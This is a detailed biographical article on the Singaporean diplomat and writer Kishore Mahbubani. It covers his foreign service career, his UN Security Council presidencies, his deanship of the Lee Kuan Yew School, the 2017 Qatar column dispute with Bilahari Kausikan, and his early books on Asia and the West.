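# Kishore Mahbubani: Singapore diplomat, founding dean and writer on Asia's rise

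## How did Mahbubani rise in Singapore's foreign service, and what did he do at the United Nations?

Kishore Mahbubani (born 1948) is a Singaporean former diplomat and a writer on international politics. His books argue that Western dominance in world affairs is ending and that the West should adapt to Asia's return. He spent 33 years in Singapore's foreign service, from 1971 to 2004, and served twice as its Permanent Representative (ambassador) to the United Nations (UN). From 2004 to 2017 he led the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He is now a Distinguished Fellow at the university's Asia Research Institute.

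Singapore is an island city-state at the southern end of the Malay Peninsula. It became independent in 1965, when it separated from Malaysia after two uneasy years in the federation, and the People's Action Party (PAP) has governed it since. As in Britain, an elected politician heads each ministry as its minister, and a career official, the Permanent Secretary, runs it under the minister. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister until 1990. Two of his colleagues also took an interest in the young Mahbubani: Goh Keng Swee, who planned the economy and later ran defence, and S. Rajaratnam, the first foreign minister.

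### Early life and first postings

Most public information about Mahbubani's childhood comes from his 2024 memoir, *Living the Asian Century*, and from interviews he gave about it. His parents were Sindhi-speaking Hindus who left Sindh, now in Pakistan, after the partition of British India. The family was poor. The historian Coclanis recounts in *Review* (2025), an essay on the memoir, that Mahbubani's father drank, gambled and could not hold a job, and went to prison for nine months in 1962 after gambling away his employer's money. Mahbubani's mother separated from her husband that year. At six, Mahbubani was on a school feeding programme for undernourished children.

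Mahbubani did not expect to go to university. In 1967 he was selling textiles for 150 Singapore dollars a month when the government offered him a President's Scholarship worth 250, he told the Straits Times journalist Tan (2024) in *'I've been misunderstood many times,' says former diplomat Kishore Mahbubani*. According to Coclanis, he had applied for neither the scholarship nor a university place, and he accepted because the scholarship paid better than the shop. He studied philosophy and graduated with first-class honours in 1971. He also edited the student newspaper, where he wrote against PAP positions.

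Those pieces did not keep him out of government. The PAP of the time regularly recruited talented young critics, and Coclanis names two others, Tommy Koh and Chan Heng Chee, who also became prominent ambassadors. Mahbubani's scholarship required him to work for the state for five years in any case. The state sent him to the Foreign Ministry, where he planned to stay three or four years before becoming a philosophy professor, as he recalled in the newspaper interview *Kishore Mahbubani* (2024).

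In June 1973, aged 24, Mahbubani took charge of Singapore's embassy in Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, as chargé d'affaires, a diplomat who heads a mission without being an ambassador. The Khmer Rouge, a communist insurgent movement, had the city under siege and shelled it daily. Mahbubani remembers a 500-pound bomb landing on the presidential palace next to his residence and throwing him out of bed. He got under the staircase before another bomb blew in the windows. In *Book Review*, the former Indian foreign secretary Srinivasan (2024) writes that Mahbubani became convinced that year that his task was to defend Singapore against stronger countries.

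Mahbubani took a year's leave at Dalhousie University in Canada, where he wrote a master's thesis in philosophy. The year ended his wish to be a professor, because he found academic politics worse than bureaucratic politics. The degree was still useful. Mahbubani (2017) recalls in *The day I lectured on Marx to Goh Keng Swee* that Goh, alarmed by the communist victory in Vietnam, had him fly down from Kuala Lumpur once a week for six weeks to lecture on Marxism to more than 100 defence officials.

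Mahbubani was posted to Kuala Lumpur from 1976 to 1979, a delicate assignment because Malaysia and Singapore still resented each other over the separation. In *Singapore*, an article based on the memoir, Subramanian (2025) describes a dinner where his job was to take notes while Lee tried to charm Mahathir Mohamad, an old rival who was then Malaysia's deputy prime minister. Srinivasan notes that Mahbubani's own high commissioner strongly disagreed with his closing report on the rift between the two countries.

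After three years at headquarters he went to Washington in 1982 as deputy chief of mission, the second-ranking post in an embassy. He was young for the post. Coclanis partly attributes his fast promotion to Singapore's civil service having borrowed a method from the oil company Shell for grading staff on their "current estimated potential" as well as on what they had already done. In August 1984, at 35, he succeeded Koh as Permanent Representative in New York.

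### The campaign over Cambodia

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on conflicts are recommendations, so it cannot force an army to withdraw, but its votes can deny a government legitimacy. Mahbubani's main task in his first term was to gather such votes against Vietnam.

The Khmer Rouge had captured Phnom Penh in 1975 and presided over the deaths of well over a million Cambodians. In late 1978 Vietnam invaded, drove them out and installed a friendly government protected by its troops. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Singapore's regional organisation, treated the invasion as a breach of international law and demanded a withdrawal. *Hopes for Kampuchea*, a newspaper editorial of February 1982, quotes the Philippine foreign minister, Carlos Romulo, as ruling out any political solution while 200,000 Vietnamese troops remained.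 ("Kampuchea" was the usual name for Cambodia at the time.) A doctoral thesis, *The Third Indochina War and the Rise of ASEAN's diplomatic coherence 1979-1991*, ranks Singapore as Vietnam's harshest critic in ASEAN, with Malaysia a little more moderate and Indonesia on a "dual track".

Singapore was vehement even though it bordered neither country. Wong (2011), in *Speech by Former Deputy Prime Minister Wong Kan Seng*, insisted that the policy had never been about Singapore's relations with Vietnam. Singapore was worried about the precedent. If a large country could replace a small neighbour's government by force, and the world came to accept the result because the old government had been vile, then small states' protection under international law would depend on how others judged their rulers. Singapore, a very small state between two much larger ones, could not enforce the rule itself,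 and the General Assembly was one of the few places where its vote counted as much as any other country's.

Mahbubani had argued in print for a Vietnamese withdrawal from Cambodia before he reached New York. Mahbubani (1998), in *Archive*, lists his article "The Kampuchean Problem: A Southeast Asian Perception" under the winter 1983/84 issue of the American journal Foreign Affairs. In it he set out how other countries could and should induce Vietnam to leave, and argued that a withdrawal would make all of mainland Southeast Asia more secure. Coclanis reports that no Singaporean had published in the journal before. Mahbubani was then the second-ranking diplomat in Singapore's Washington embassy, so the article is best read as his government's case to the American readers whose support ASEAN needed.

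At the UN, the ASEAN ambassadors had to get friendly delegates into their seats in time for the vote. When too many were missing, they sent Mahbubani to the podium to talk without notes until the hall filled, according to Subramanian, who draws on the memoir. The resolutions passed year after year by wide margins.

A serious objection to ASEAN's diplomacy is that it helped keep Cambodia's UN seat away from the government that actually ran the country, even though Vietnam's invasion had ended the mass killing. The ousted Khmer Rouge regime held the seat until 1982, when it passed to a coalition in exile made up of the Khmer Rouge and two non-communist groups. The Khmer Rouge had the strongest army of the three. Defenders of the policy answered that seating the new government would have ratified a conquest, and that the coalition gave Cambodians an alternative to both Vietnam and Pol Pot, the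 Khmer Rouge leader. The argument against ratifying a conquest supports the demand for Vietnam's withdrawal, but it gives much weaker support to the choice of who should hold the seat, because the General Assembly could have condemned the occupation and left the seat empty.

ASEAN had settled this arrangement two years before Mahbubani arrived, but he never disowned it. The title of his 1993 essay, "Pol Pot: The Paradox of Moral Correctness", suggests that he thought moral revulsion was a poor guide to ending the war. Vietnam withdrew its troops in September 1989. By then its patron, the Soviet Union, was cutting its commitments abroad, so it is hard to say how much the votes in New York contributed to the withdrawal.

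When Israel's president made an official visit to Singapore in 1986, crowds protested in Malaysia and Indonesia. Mahbubani credits his friend Zuhdi Labib Terzi, the Palestinian representative at the UN, with persuading the Palestine Liberation Organization to stay neutral. That autumn Mahbubani also wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the United States was not paying too large a share of the UN's costs.

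### Passed over in 1989, Permanent Secretary in 1993

His rise stopped when he came home in January 1989. He had hoped for political office, which Coclanis thinks probably meant foreign minister. Instead he became a deputy secretary in the ministry, which in his words "was clearly not a promotion". He was 40 and suspected that his career had peaked.

The only account of the reasons is Mahbubani's. He told Tan that a minister had invited him to join the PAP and that Lee asked him "hostile" questions at the interview, including why he had no friends. "I got rejected for a job that I was asked to apply for," he said. Lee had been dead for nine years when this account was published. It is easier to believe, though, because some of it reflects badly on Mahbubani. He reports that one superior called him a "deeply insecure person" in an appraisal, and that he later learned others had filed pages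 of criticism without telling him. He accepts that he came across as cocky.

A mid-career fellowship at Harvard's Center for International Affairs in 1991–92 gave Mahbubani time to read and write. Three papers from that year appeared in American journals, and colleagues in Singapore began to see him as the "academic" among the civil servants. This reputation led to an offer to become founding director of the Civil Service College, which trains public officials. He hesitated at first, but he set up the college and left in October 1993 to become Permanent Secretary of the Foreign Ministry, the position he had wanted all along. Some biographies date this appointment to 1994, but Coclanis gives October 1993, and *About Kishore Mahbubani*, the official biography on his website, also gives 1993.

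His decisions over the next five years are difficult to establish. A Permanent Secretary privately advises the minister who answers for policy in public, so a policy seldom carries the official's name, and the accounts by Coclanis and Srinivasan both depend on the memoir. The clearest episode in them came after Mahbubani held talks with his Malaysian counterpart, when Lee, no longer prime minister but still powerful, sharply criticised him for exaggerating his influence at home. Srinivasan adds that the backing of the new prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, mattered to Mahbubani in those years. Relations with Lee cannot have broken down altogether, since by Mahbubani's own account Lee had him to lunch with Koh and Chan every few months in the mid-1990s to test ideas about world events. One subject that puzzled them was President Bill Clinton, who had little interest in Singapore and under whom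 its leaders lost their easy access to the White House.

His publications from this period are easier to trace than his decisions. While he headed the ministry, he published essays in Foreign Affairs, Survival and The Washington Quarterly, which was unusual for a serving civil servant. In 1998 the government awarded him its Public Administration Medal (Gold) and sent him back to New York, to the job he had first held at 35. He told Tan that it felt like "the single biggest demotion of my life".

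### Two months as president of the Security Council

The main aims of the second posting, according to Srinivasan, were to win Singapore a seat on the Security Council and to hold off American efforts to raise Singapore's compulsory contribution to the UN budget. The Council can impose sanctions, send peacekeepers and authorise force, and all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), and the other ten are elected for two years. A resolution passes with nine votes in favour unless a permanent member vetoes it.

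Singapore won a seat on the Security Council for 2001 and 2002. The Council's presidency passes each month to the next of its fifteen members in English alphabetical order, so a country on a two-year term presides once or twice. Singapore presided in January 2001 and May 2002. United Nations (2001) announced that January that Mahbubani was succeeding Sergey Lavrov of Russia. Some biographical pages describe the two months as a single term of seventeen months, but the rules do not allow this, and other countries presided in between.

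*The UN Security Council Handbook*, published by the independent organisation Security Council Report, lists what a president may do. The president calls meetings, approves the provisional agenda, gives speakers the floor and rules on points of order, though members can challenge those rulings. He plans the month's programme with the other members, and most presidents add a debate or two on subjects that interest their own government. He has no extra vote, and he needs the agreement of all fifteen members to read out a statement on the Council's behalf.

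Singapore used its first month on the Security Council to take up a complaint from the countries that supply soldiers for UN peacekeeping. They complained that the Council decided where their troops went and what risks they ran, but consulted them too late or not at all. Singapore circulated two background papers and called an open debate for 16 January 2001. According to the United Nations' *37 Speakers, Including 21 Troop Contributors, Address Council* (2001), Jordan's ambassador objected that a few countries outside the Council carried most of the danger, and several speakers wanted the Council to set up ad hoc bodies for consulting the troop contributors. The American representative doubted that new machinery was necessary. Singapore's foreign minister, S. Jayakumar, had flown in to chair the meeting in place of Mahbubani, which he could do because the presidency belongs to the country.

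On 31 January 2001 the Council agreed to set up a working group on peacekeeping, and Mahbubani read out the decision (United Nations, 2001). This result owed more to Singapore's presidency than any other that month, because Singapore chose the subject, framed the questions and got a decision fifteen days after the debate.

Much of the Council's other business would have come up under any president. Mahbubani (2001) noted in *Letter dated 12 April 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Singapore* that the Council had assigned the chairs of its ten sanctions committees in the first week of the month and renewed four peacekeeping mandates, in Croatia, Georgia, Lebanon and East Timor. Resolution 1337 kept the force in Lebanon for six more months. On 26 January the Council held a day-long debate on East Timor, which the UN was governing during its transition from Indonesian rule to independence.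 Resolution 1338 then extended the UN administration there by a year and urged it to hand more authority to the Timorese, as summarised in the United Nations' *Afghanistan, Terrorism, Africa, Continuing Middle East Violence Among Crucial Issues* (2002).

In April 2002 Israeli forces fought Palestinian militants in the Jenin refugee camp in the West Bank, and the Security Council welcomed a plan by Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, to send a fact-finding team. On 1 May Annan told the Council that he was disbanding the team, and Arab states tabled a draft resolution in response. According to Mahbubani (2002), in *Letter dated 20 June 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Singapore*, he helped members look for other wordings, and shortly before midnight he invited all fifteen heads of delegation to his office to seek a solution, but they did not find one. The Council went into its chamber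 to vote on the Arab draft but postponed the vote. It then asked him to prepare a letter to Annan, but by the next morning members could not agree on that either. After a debate with 38 speakers on 3 May, the Council adjourned without acting. This is Mahbubani's own account, but he consulted the other members on it before circulating it as a UN document.

He was frank with reporters about such limits. On 6 May, one asked why the Council had renewed its sanctions on Liberia without extending them to timber and shipping. According to the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Security Council President* (2002), he replied that there had been "no consensus", which he called "a wonderful euphemism".

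On 14 May the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1409, which changed the sanctions on Iraq, despite strong reservations from Syria. Until then the Council's sanctions committee had been able to hold up a wide range of civilian imports. Under the new system, the committee reviewed only goods on a 300-page list of items with a possible military use, and UN officials checked everything else, according to the US government text *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List*. Resolution 1410 created a support mission for East Timor from 20 May, the day of its independence. The Council also suspended a travel ban on leaders of the Angolan rebel movement UNITA for 90 days, according to United Nations (2002), and heard three children describe their experience of war. The Iraq resolution came out of negotiations that had begun the year before, and these records do not show that Mahbubani shaped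 its substance.

The Council renewed its observer force on the Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria, for seven months instead of the usual six to match the UN budget cycle. Japan, which contributed personnel, protested to Mahbubani in writing that nobody had warned the troop contributors. Singapore had championed a similar complaint sixteen months earlier.

An elected member could influence the Council's procedures. Singapore ended May with a meeting to review the month's work and circulated a summary of the suggestions, signed by Mahbubani's colleague Christine Lee. Lee (2002), in *Letter dated 6 June 2002 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, recorded calls for more public meetings and for regular briefings to countries outside the Council, and general disappointment over Jenin. The Council also agreed that month on a new format for its annual report. Mahbubani later told members that the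 report had shrunk from 571 pages to about 291, saving roughly $300,000.

He gave those figures in September 2002, in the fullest assessment of the Council he made while serving on it. In the verbatim record, United Nations' *Security Council, 4616th meeting* (2002), he called it "one of the most conservative institutions in the world today" and noted that its rules of procedure were still provisional after 57 years. He thought the year had been good overall, citing East Timor, Sierra Leone and the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. But he complained that urgent matters crowded out important ones. He called Somalia and Liberia "strategic orphans" that the Council had neglected until elected members took them up, Norway for Somalia and Mexico for Liberia.

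He was blunter in his memoir, where he recalls that the permanent members called the elected ones "tourists", people passing through a place that others owned. *Of Foxes and Chickens*, the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's study of power in the Council, also uses the word as a heading in its chapter on elected members. He concluded that a country's power counts for more there than its ambassador's personality, and that the United States dominated both the Council and the UN's staff. His record as Council president fits that view fairly well. He could get a neglected complaint onto the agenda and shorten a report, but a night spent trying to persuade members in his office changed nothing on Jenin.

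He served in New York until 2004, through the American-led invasion of Iraq, which Singapore supported. By 2003 he had held almost every senior post in the foreign service. He was 54 and considering joining a think tank in the United States.

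## What did he build at the Lee Kuan Yew School, and how did his deanship end?

An unexpected offer from home kept Mahbubani from joining an American think tank. The National University of Singapore wanted him as the first dean of its new graduate school of public policy, named after Lee Kuan Yew. According to Coclanis, he accepted eagerly. He started in August 2004 and stayed for more than thirteen years.

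### A school for Asia's officials

Goh Chok Tong, then prime minister, had announced the Lee Kuan Yew School in September 2003 at a dinner for Lee's 80th birthday. In *Speech by Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong*, Goh (2003) said the aim was to make Singapore "a global point of reference" for the study of public policy. Most of the students would come from the region. The new school took over the university's Public Policy Programme, which the university had set up with Harvard's Kennedy School of Government in 1992 to train Southeast Asian officials. At the official opening, Lee (2005) said in *Managing Globalization* that he also wanted the school to study China and India, and to offer scholars and officials from both countries a "neutral venue" for comparing how they governed.

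The government put up the first S$25 million with the announcement and asked donors for S$38 million more. Both sums were to be shared with a television documentary on Singapore's history. The Totalisator Board, which runs legal betting in Singapore, also promised S$5 million a year for ten years towards running costs.

A much larger gift followed in March 2007, when the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, an old friend of Lee's, gave S$100 million through his foundation and two of his companies. The government matched it. The Li Ka Shing Foundation's *S$100 million gift made to the Lee Kuan Yew School* (2007) describes an endowment for professorships and more than 40 scholarships a year. For the fifth anniversary in 2009, Mahbubani set out to raise S$5 million and raised S$16.5 million, which the government doubled. By the time he left, the endowment was above S$500 million, according to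 Coclanis, who gives him much of the credit. He was evidently good at raising money, but the school carried Lee's name and the government matched the largest gifts dollar for dollar.

Enrolment grew from 64 students in 2004 to 256 three years later, according to *Speech by Minister Mentor Lee Kuan Yew at the Dedication Ceremony* (Lee, 2007). In the Li Ka Shing Foundation's *Lee Kuan Yew School celebrates 5th anniversary with a gala dinner* (2009), Mahbubani puts enrolment at 337 students from 52 countries and territories, and gives a lower starting figure of 40. The school was then about to open a master's programme in Chinese for senior officials from China's central, provincial and city governments.

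When he stepped down, the National University of Singapore's *Kishore Mahbubani to retire as LKY School Dean* (2017) listed more than 2,350 graduate alumni in 80 countries and over 11,000 people trained on short executive courses. The school had received more than 1,300 applications for its master's programmes that year, a record.

The figures for alumni, trainees, endowment and applications show the school's size, wealth and popularity, but not the quality of its teaching or research. Without the number of places, the application figures also do not show how selective it was. The school became the first Asian member of a network founded by policy schools at Columbia, the London School of Economics and Sciences Po in Paris, which shows that well-known schools were willing to be associated with it. This is the closest to an outside judgement in the university's announcement. Coclanis calls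 it perhaps the finest school of its type in Asia, but he cites no ranking, and the university made a similar claim about its own school.

Goh, who by 2017 chaired the school's governing board, said that Mahbubani had built it "from scratch", although in 2003 Goh had told the birthday guests that it would not be starting from scratch. The earlier statement is more accurate about the school's origins, but the programme it inherited was small, with at most 64 students in 2004. The school has kept growing since Mahbubani left. In Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2024), it reported over 32,000 executive participants. About two-thirds of them came after his deanship, if the school still counts them in the same way.

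### The Qatar article

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar, a small and very rich Gulf state, and accused it of supporting terrorist groups. Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border, which had carried as much as 40 per cent of its food. In *Qatar*, a Straits Times column published on 1 July, Mahbubani (2017) declined to judge who was right and drew three lessons for Singapore. The first was that "small states must always behave like small states", and the other two were to cherish ASEAN and to cherish the UN.

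He argued that Qatar was wrong to think that money and American friendship allowed it to act like a middle power. He cited its sanctions against Syria in 2011 and its part in the American-led bombing there in 2014. This was a weak example, as he half admitted, because Qatar had been on the same side as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in Syria. Its intervention there could not explain why they turned on it. He called it part of a larger pattern but did not describe the rest of it.

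Mahbubani argued that Singapore, as a small state, should be "very restrained" in commenting on matters that involve great powers. His main example was the South China Sea. In 2016 an international tribunal had ruled against China's claims there, in a case brought by the Philippines. Mahbubani thought Singapore should have been more circumspect about the ruling, especially as the Philippines itself did not want to press it. He did not mention that Hong Kong had held nine of the Singapore army's armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan. They were held for about two months, according to The Edge Malaysia, and many people took this as China's reprisal for Singapore's comments.

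An obvious objection was that Lee Kuan Yew had spoken freely about great powers all his life. Mahbubani agreed that Lee "never acted as a leader of a small state", but thought Lee had earned this freedom as a statesman whom the great powers respected. Lee had died in 2015, and Mahbubani argued that Singapore should change its behaviour because it would probably never have another leader of his standing.

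Mahbubani also cited the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Singapore had supported while he was at the UN. The Security Council had not endorsed the invasion, and Kofi Annan called it illegal. By Mahbubani's account, Singapore supported it anyway because it "prudently followed our geopolitical interests, not our principles". He was well placed to know, though this is one participant's explanation, written fourteen years later to support an argument. If he is right, Singapore's diplomacy had been less consistently principled than its officials liked to say. But the example gives little support to his advice to keep quiet, since Singapore took a side in a dispute that had split the Council's permanent members. It is also hard to reconcile with his lesson about the UN, since later in the column he calls the UN the best friend of small states and lists the same invasion among those the UN Charter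 had failed to prevent.

Mahbubani's lesson about ASEAN had an arithmetic problem. He pointed out that the organisation's secretariat had a budget of only S$26 million, asked whether members could make it 1,000 times larger, and said this would not take a lot of money, though it would take S$26 billion a year. He compared the cost with the S$900 million that Singapore spent on the People's Association, its network of community organisations, but a tenth of the new budget would have been S$2.6 billion, nearly three times as much. His critics did not challenge the figures because they did not object to his aim.

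### The reply from the foreign policy establishment

Bilahari Kausikan, an ambassador-at-large who had once worked under Mahbubani, replied on Facebook within a day. *Ambassador-at-large Bilahari Kausikan rebuts LKY School of Public Policy dean Kishore Mahbubani* (Lay, 2017) reprinted the post in full. Kausikan accepted what Mahbubani had written about regional organisations and the UN, but called the first lesson "muddled, mendacious and indeed dangerous". He also recalled that Mahbubani used to urge Singapore to punch above its weight.

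Kausikan's main point was that Mahbubani had reversed cause and effect. The great powers came to respect Lee because he and his colleagues stood firm when they had to; they had not let him speak because they already respected him. Kausikan said that in 1981 the American official John Holdridge threatened to complain to Lee, and warned of "blood on the floor", unless Singapore's foreign minister, S. Dhanabalan, did what Washington wanted at an international meeting, and that Dhanabalan refused. Kausikan added that Mahbubani had been in the delegation and ought to remember.

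Kausikan's other main example came from Confrontation, Indonesia's campaign against Malaysia in the 1960s, when two Indonesian marines killed civilians in Singapore. President Suharto asked Singapore to spare the marines, but it hanged them after their appeals failed. Some years later Lee laid flowers on their graves, and he and Suharto became long-time friends. Kausikan asked what Suharto would have concluded if Singapore had given way because Indonesia was big.

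K. Shanmugam, a former foreign minister who was then minister for home affairs and law, called Kausikan's answer "brilliant" in a post the next day (Chan, 2017, *Ex-Foreign Minister K Shanmugam reminds Kishore Mahbubani of fundamentals*). He found Mahbubani's article intellectually questionable and objected that it quoted, without context, the Greek historian Thucydides's line that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. He also argued that nearly every country is bigger than Singapore, and once Singapore shows one of them that it will give in, the others will expect the same.

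The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the matter with his officers at a meeting on 17 July. He told them to be ready to disagree with other countries "without being gratuitously disagreeable", according to *#TIL Singapore's Core Foreign Policy Principles* on the government website SG101. *Vivian Balakrishnan's recent foreign policy speech echoes 1st Foreign Minister S Rajaratnam's* (Chng, 2017) lists another of his principles, that Singapore must not become a vassal state.

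### Where the two sides disagreed

Part of the quarrel was about the word "always". Taken literally, Mahbubani's rule would have Singapore give way to larger countries in everything, and his critics mostly attacked that reading, but his column made an exception. He compared Singapore to a small animal that keeps out of the way of a charging elephant unless it is charging over the small animal's home territory. The marines had killed people in Singapore, so this exception would have let Singapore hang them. Kausikan never denied that size matters. In a talk that October, *Why Small Countries Should Not Behave Like A Small Country* (2018), he agreed that Singapore has to be aware of the constraints of being small, but said it should not let them limit its ambition. In a commentary, *Discretion and principled firmness not mutually exclusive* (2017), Goh Wee Shian sensibly argued that a country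 can be firm about its own interests and careful about other people's quarrels.

They did disagree about what Singapore should do when great powers argue over a rule that matters to it but its own territory is not at stake. Mahbubani would have had it say less about the South China Sea ruling. Shanmugam's point about precedent counts against this. So does the 1981 clash, if Kausikan remembers it correctly, because a great power pressed Singapore abroad and Singapore refused. The detention of the army vehicles is weak evidence for either side, since Mahbubani could have cited it as a consequence of speaking out, and Kausikan as the kind of pressure that increases when a country gives in to it.

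Kausikan's October talk explains why he had been so harsh. Singapore has a Chinese majority but treats equality between its races as a founding principle, and he complained that China keeps calling it a Chinese country. He distinguished between accepting China's rise as a fact and accepting its superiority as a norm, and feared that some Singaporeans would slip from the first to the second. Mahbubani's article did not discuss this risk within Singapore. Still, making a quieter statement about a tribunal's ruling is very different from accepting Chinese superiority, and Kausikan asserted the connection more than he demonstrated it.

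They also disagreed about whether Lee's standing died with him. Kausikan had the stronger argument on this point, partly for a reason he gave only in October, that other governments listen to Singapore's diplomats because their country is successful. That success continued after Lee's death in 2015. Kausikan's historical cases prove less than he wanted, because he chose only occasions when standing firm had worked.

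Nearly 40 months into the blockade of Qatar, Coates Ulrichsen's *The Blockade of Qatar and Lessons for Small States* found that it had neither isolated the country nor forced it to accept its neighbours' demands. Qatar had finished a large new port in 2016 and had already worked out which imports it depended on, so its officials found other suppliers within days. It also took its complaints to the International Court of Justice and other international bodies. Mahbubani had held Qatar up as a warning, so the fact that it withstood the blockade counts against his first lesson, though few small states have Qatar's gas revenues or host an American military headquarters. Qatar's use of international courts and agencies gives some support to his lesson about the UN.

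Ahmed Hashim's view of Qatar was closer to Mahbubani's. His chapter in Haddad, Miller and colleagues' *The Statecraft of Small States* (2020) describes Qatar as overreaching with diplomacy and money because it lacked the military strength to back them up. But Singapore is a poor match for Qatar in his comparison, because it has spent decades building the best-equipped forces in Southeast Asia.

Neither Coates Ulrichsen nor the press reports of that autumn record any answer from Mahbubani to his critics.

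### The expulsion of Huang Jing

On 4 August 2017, a month after the article, Singapore cancelled the permanent residence of Huang Jing and his wife and banned them both permanently. Huang, a US citizen, directed the school's Centre on Asia and Globalisation. In *Cancellation of Singapore Permanent Residence (SPR) Status* (2017), the Ministry of Home Affairs accused him of being an "agent of influence of a foreign country" who had knowingly worked with that country's intelligence organisations to sway Singapore's foreign policy and public opinion.

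According to the ministry, Huang gave supposedly privileged information to a senior member of the LKY School so that it would reach the government. The senior member passed it to very senior officials, who did not act on it. The ministry did not name the foreign country or the senior member, and it did not accuse the senior member of knowing what Huang was doing. As AP noted, it also did not explain what the information was. Some journalists and later writers have named a country, but the ministry's statement gives no basis for doing so.

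Huang called the accusation "nonsense" in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese-American professor and his wife to be expelled from Singapore*. He asked why the ministry had not identified the country, and said that if it had evidence it should take him to court. The ministry did not have to go to court, because the Controller of Immigration had made the decision and appeals went to the home affairs minister, whose ruling was final. Huang and his wife appealed on 7 August and lost on 23 August, according to Tan's *MHA rejects Huang Jing's appeal to stay in S'pore* (2017). No published evidence settles whether the ministry's account or Huang's denial is correct.

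### The resignation

On 6 November 2017 Mahbubani told the governing board that he would step down at the end of the year. In *Founding Dean of Lee Kuan Yew School to Step Down*, he explains that he had just turned 69 and had undergone double heart bypass surgery the year before. After 46 years in administrative jobs, he wanted to read, reflect and write, and to "re-build my store of intellectual capital". The university gave him a nine-month sabbatical, after which he was to return before retiring fully in 2019.

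Press reports linked his retirement to the summer's controversies. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore academic who warned of perils of small countries steps down* (2017) mentioned both controversies in its opening paragraphs and noted that his statement did not refer to the article. In *Retiring Kishore Mahbubani wants to rebuild his intellectual capital*, Chan (2017) thought the Huang case would probably be remembered as the school's lowest point and saw the retirement as a chance for the school to start afresh.

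None of these reports shows that either controversy caused him to leave. Times Higher Education's *Singapore university dean to step down following controversy* (2017) reported that a university spokeswoman had told Reuters the decision was "unrelated to the article", but she was not quoted on the Huang case. In The New Paper's *Mahbubani to quit as LKY school dean*, Ong Keng Yong, a veteran diplomat who had criticised the article, warned against linking recent events so directly to the departure.

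The circumstances can be read either way. The university had no successor ready and planned to appoint an acting dean, which suggests short notice. But his heart operation came before both controversies, and he had run the school for thirteen years, which is a long time. He also stayed on the faculty, and the sabbatical that began in January 2018 gave him the time to write that he had asked for.

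## What did his books up to 2017 argue about Asia and the West?

Mahbubani published his first book, *Can Asians Think?*, in 1998, while still a civil servant, and four more on world affairs during his years as dean. In the early 1990s he mostly told Western governments to stop lecturing poor countries. By 2013 he was proposing how to allocate seats on the Security Council.

### The question in the title

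*Can Asians Think?* is a collection of essays and speeches. Mahbubani said in a 2002 Salon interview, *Can Asians think?*, that he came up with the title when an international conference on thinking met in Singapore and wanted a local speaker. He was asking why societies that led the world in the year 1000 then fell behind for most of a millennium, not about the intelligence of individuals.

The title essay, *Can Asians Think?* in The National Interest, treats its title as an exam question with three possible answers. The case for "no" is that Chinese and Arab science was far ahead of Europe's a thousand years ago, yet in the 1500s Portugal, with only a few million people, seized Goa, Malacca and Macau, and by 1998 only Japan had caught up with the West. The case for "yes" is East Asia's growth. Between 1960 and 1990, income per head in its most successful economies grew by 5.5 per cent a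 year, against 2.5 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Mahbubani also thought Asians no longer believed that development had to lead to a Western society.

In "Can Asians Think?", Mahbubani settled on "maybe" as his answer. He argued that the financial crisis that began in Thailand in July 1997 had shown that East Asian governments had not mastered economics after all. Few Asian countries were as stable as Western ones, India and Pakistan could still go to war, and in many places family connections still counted for more than ability.

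### Development before democracy

The most contested argument in the collection comes from a speech he gave in January 1993. In *An Asian Perspective on Human Rights and Freedom of the Press*, Mahbubani (1993) called the West's aggressive promotion of democracy, human rights and press freedom in the Third World "a colossal mistake". He compared poor countries to a leaking, overcrowded boat carrying hungry and sick passengers. Well-fed people on the river bank come aboard when the captain flogs someone, but they send back any passenger who tries to swim ashore.

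He argued that economic growth has to come before political freedom, because growth breaks up old social arrangements and gives more people a say. Taiwan and South Korea had grown quickly under authoritarian governments and then opened up. If the West had punished those governments in the 1960s and 1970s, he argued, it would have stopped the growth that later made the two countries freer. He doubted that a free press did much for development, since the Philippines had the longest record of press freedom in South-East Asia but the most trouble modernising, and China was developing faster than India.

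Mahbubani did accept some minimum standards for every country, including bans on torture, slavery, arbitrary killings, disappearances and the shooting of innocent demonstrators. But he also thought the West should have praised Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, for suspending parliamentary rule in 1992, and Fujimori fell short of those standards. In 2009 a Peruvian court convicted him over killings by an army death squad, some of which took place three months after he assumed emergency powers.

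The speech also explains why he never disowned ASEAN's dealings with the Khmer Rouge. At a peace conference in Paris in August 1989, Vietnam's foreign minister demanded a declaration against any return of the Khmer Rouge's genocidal policies. According to Mahbubani, the minister knew that the Khmer Rouge would refuse and wanted the talks to fail, but Western delegates were afraid to challenge him in front of their press. Mahbubani concluded that their moral stand had prolonged Cambodians' suffering.

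These arguments were part of the 1990s Asian values debate over whether Asian societies were right to put order and development before Western-style civil liberties. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *Not Decadent Beyond Repair* names Lee Kuan Yew, Mahbubani and Bilahari Kausikan as leading members of a "Singapore School" in this debate. Two decades later, Kausikan attacked Mahbubani's Qatar article.

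Mahbubani disliked the label. He told Big Think in 2008 that Asians had never rejected democracy or human rights and had objected only to how the West wanted to introduce them. He told Salon that democracy was "the only long-term destination". In *Can Asians Think?* (2002), a Carnegie Council talk in New York, he denied ever claiming that Asian values were superior and asked why, if they were, Asia had fallen so far behind.

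His denial fits the title essay better than some of his other writing. Weigel (1994), an American Catholic writer, quotes an essay from that spring in which Mahbubani wrote that many Western societies were "doing some major things fundamentally wrong" while a growing number of East Asian societies were getting the same things right. Mahbubani conceded to Salon that his tone in the early 1990s had been much sharper.

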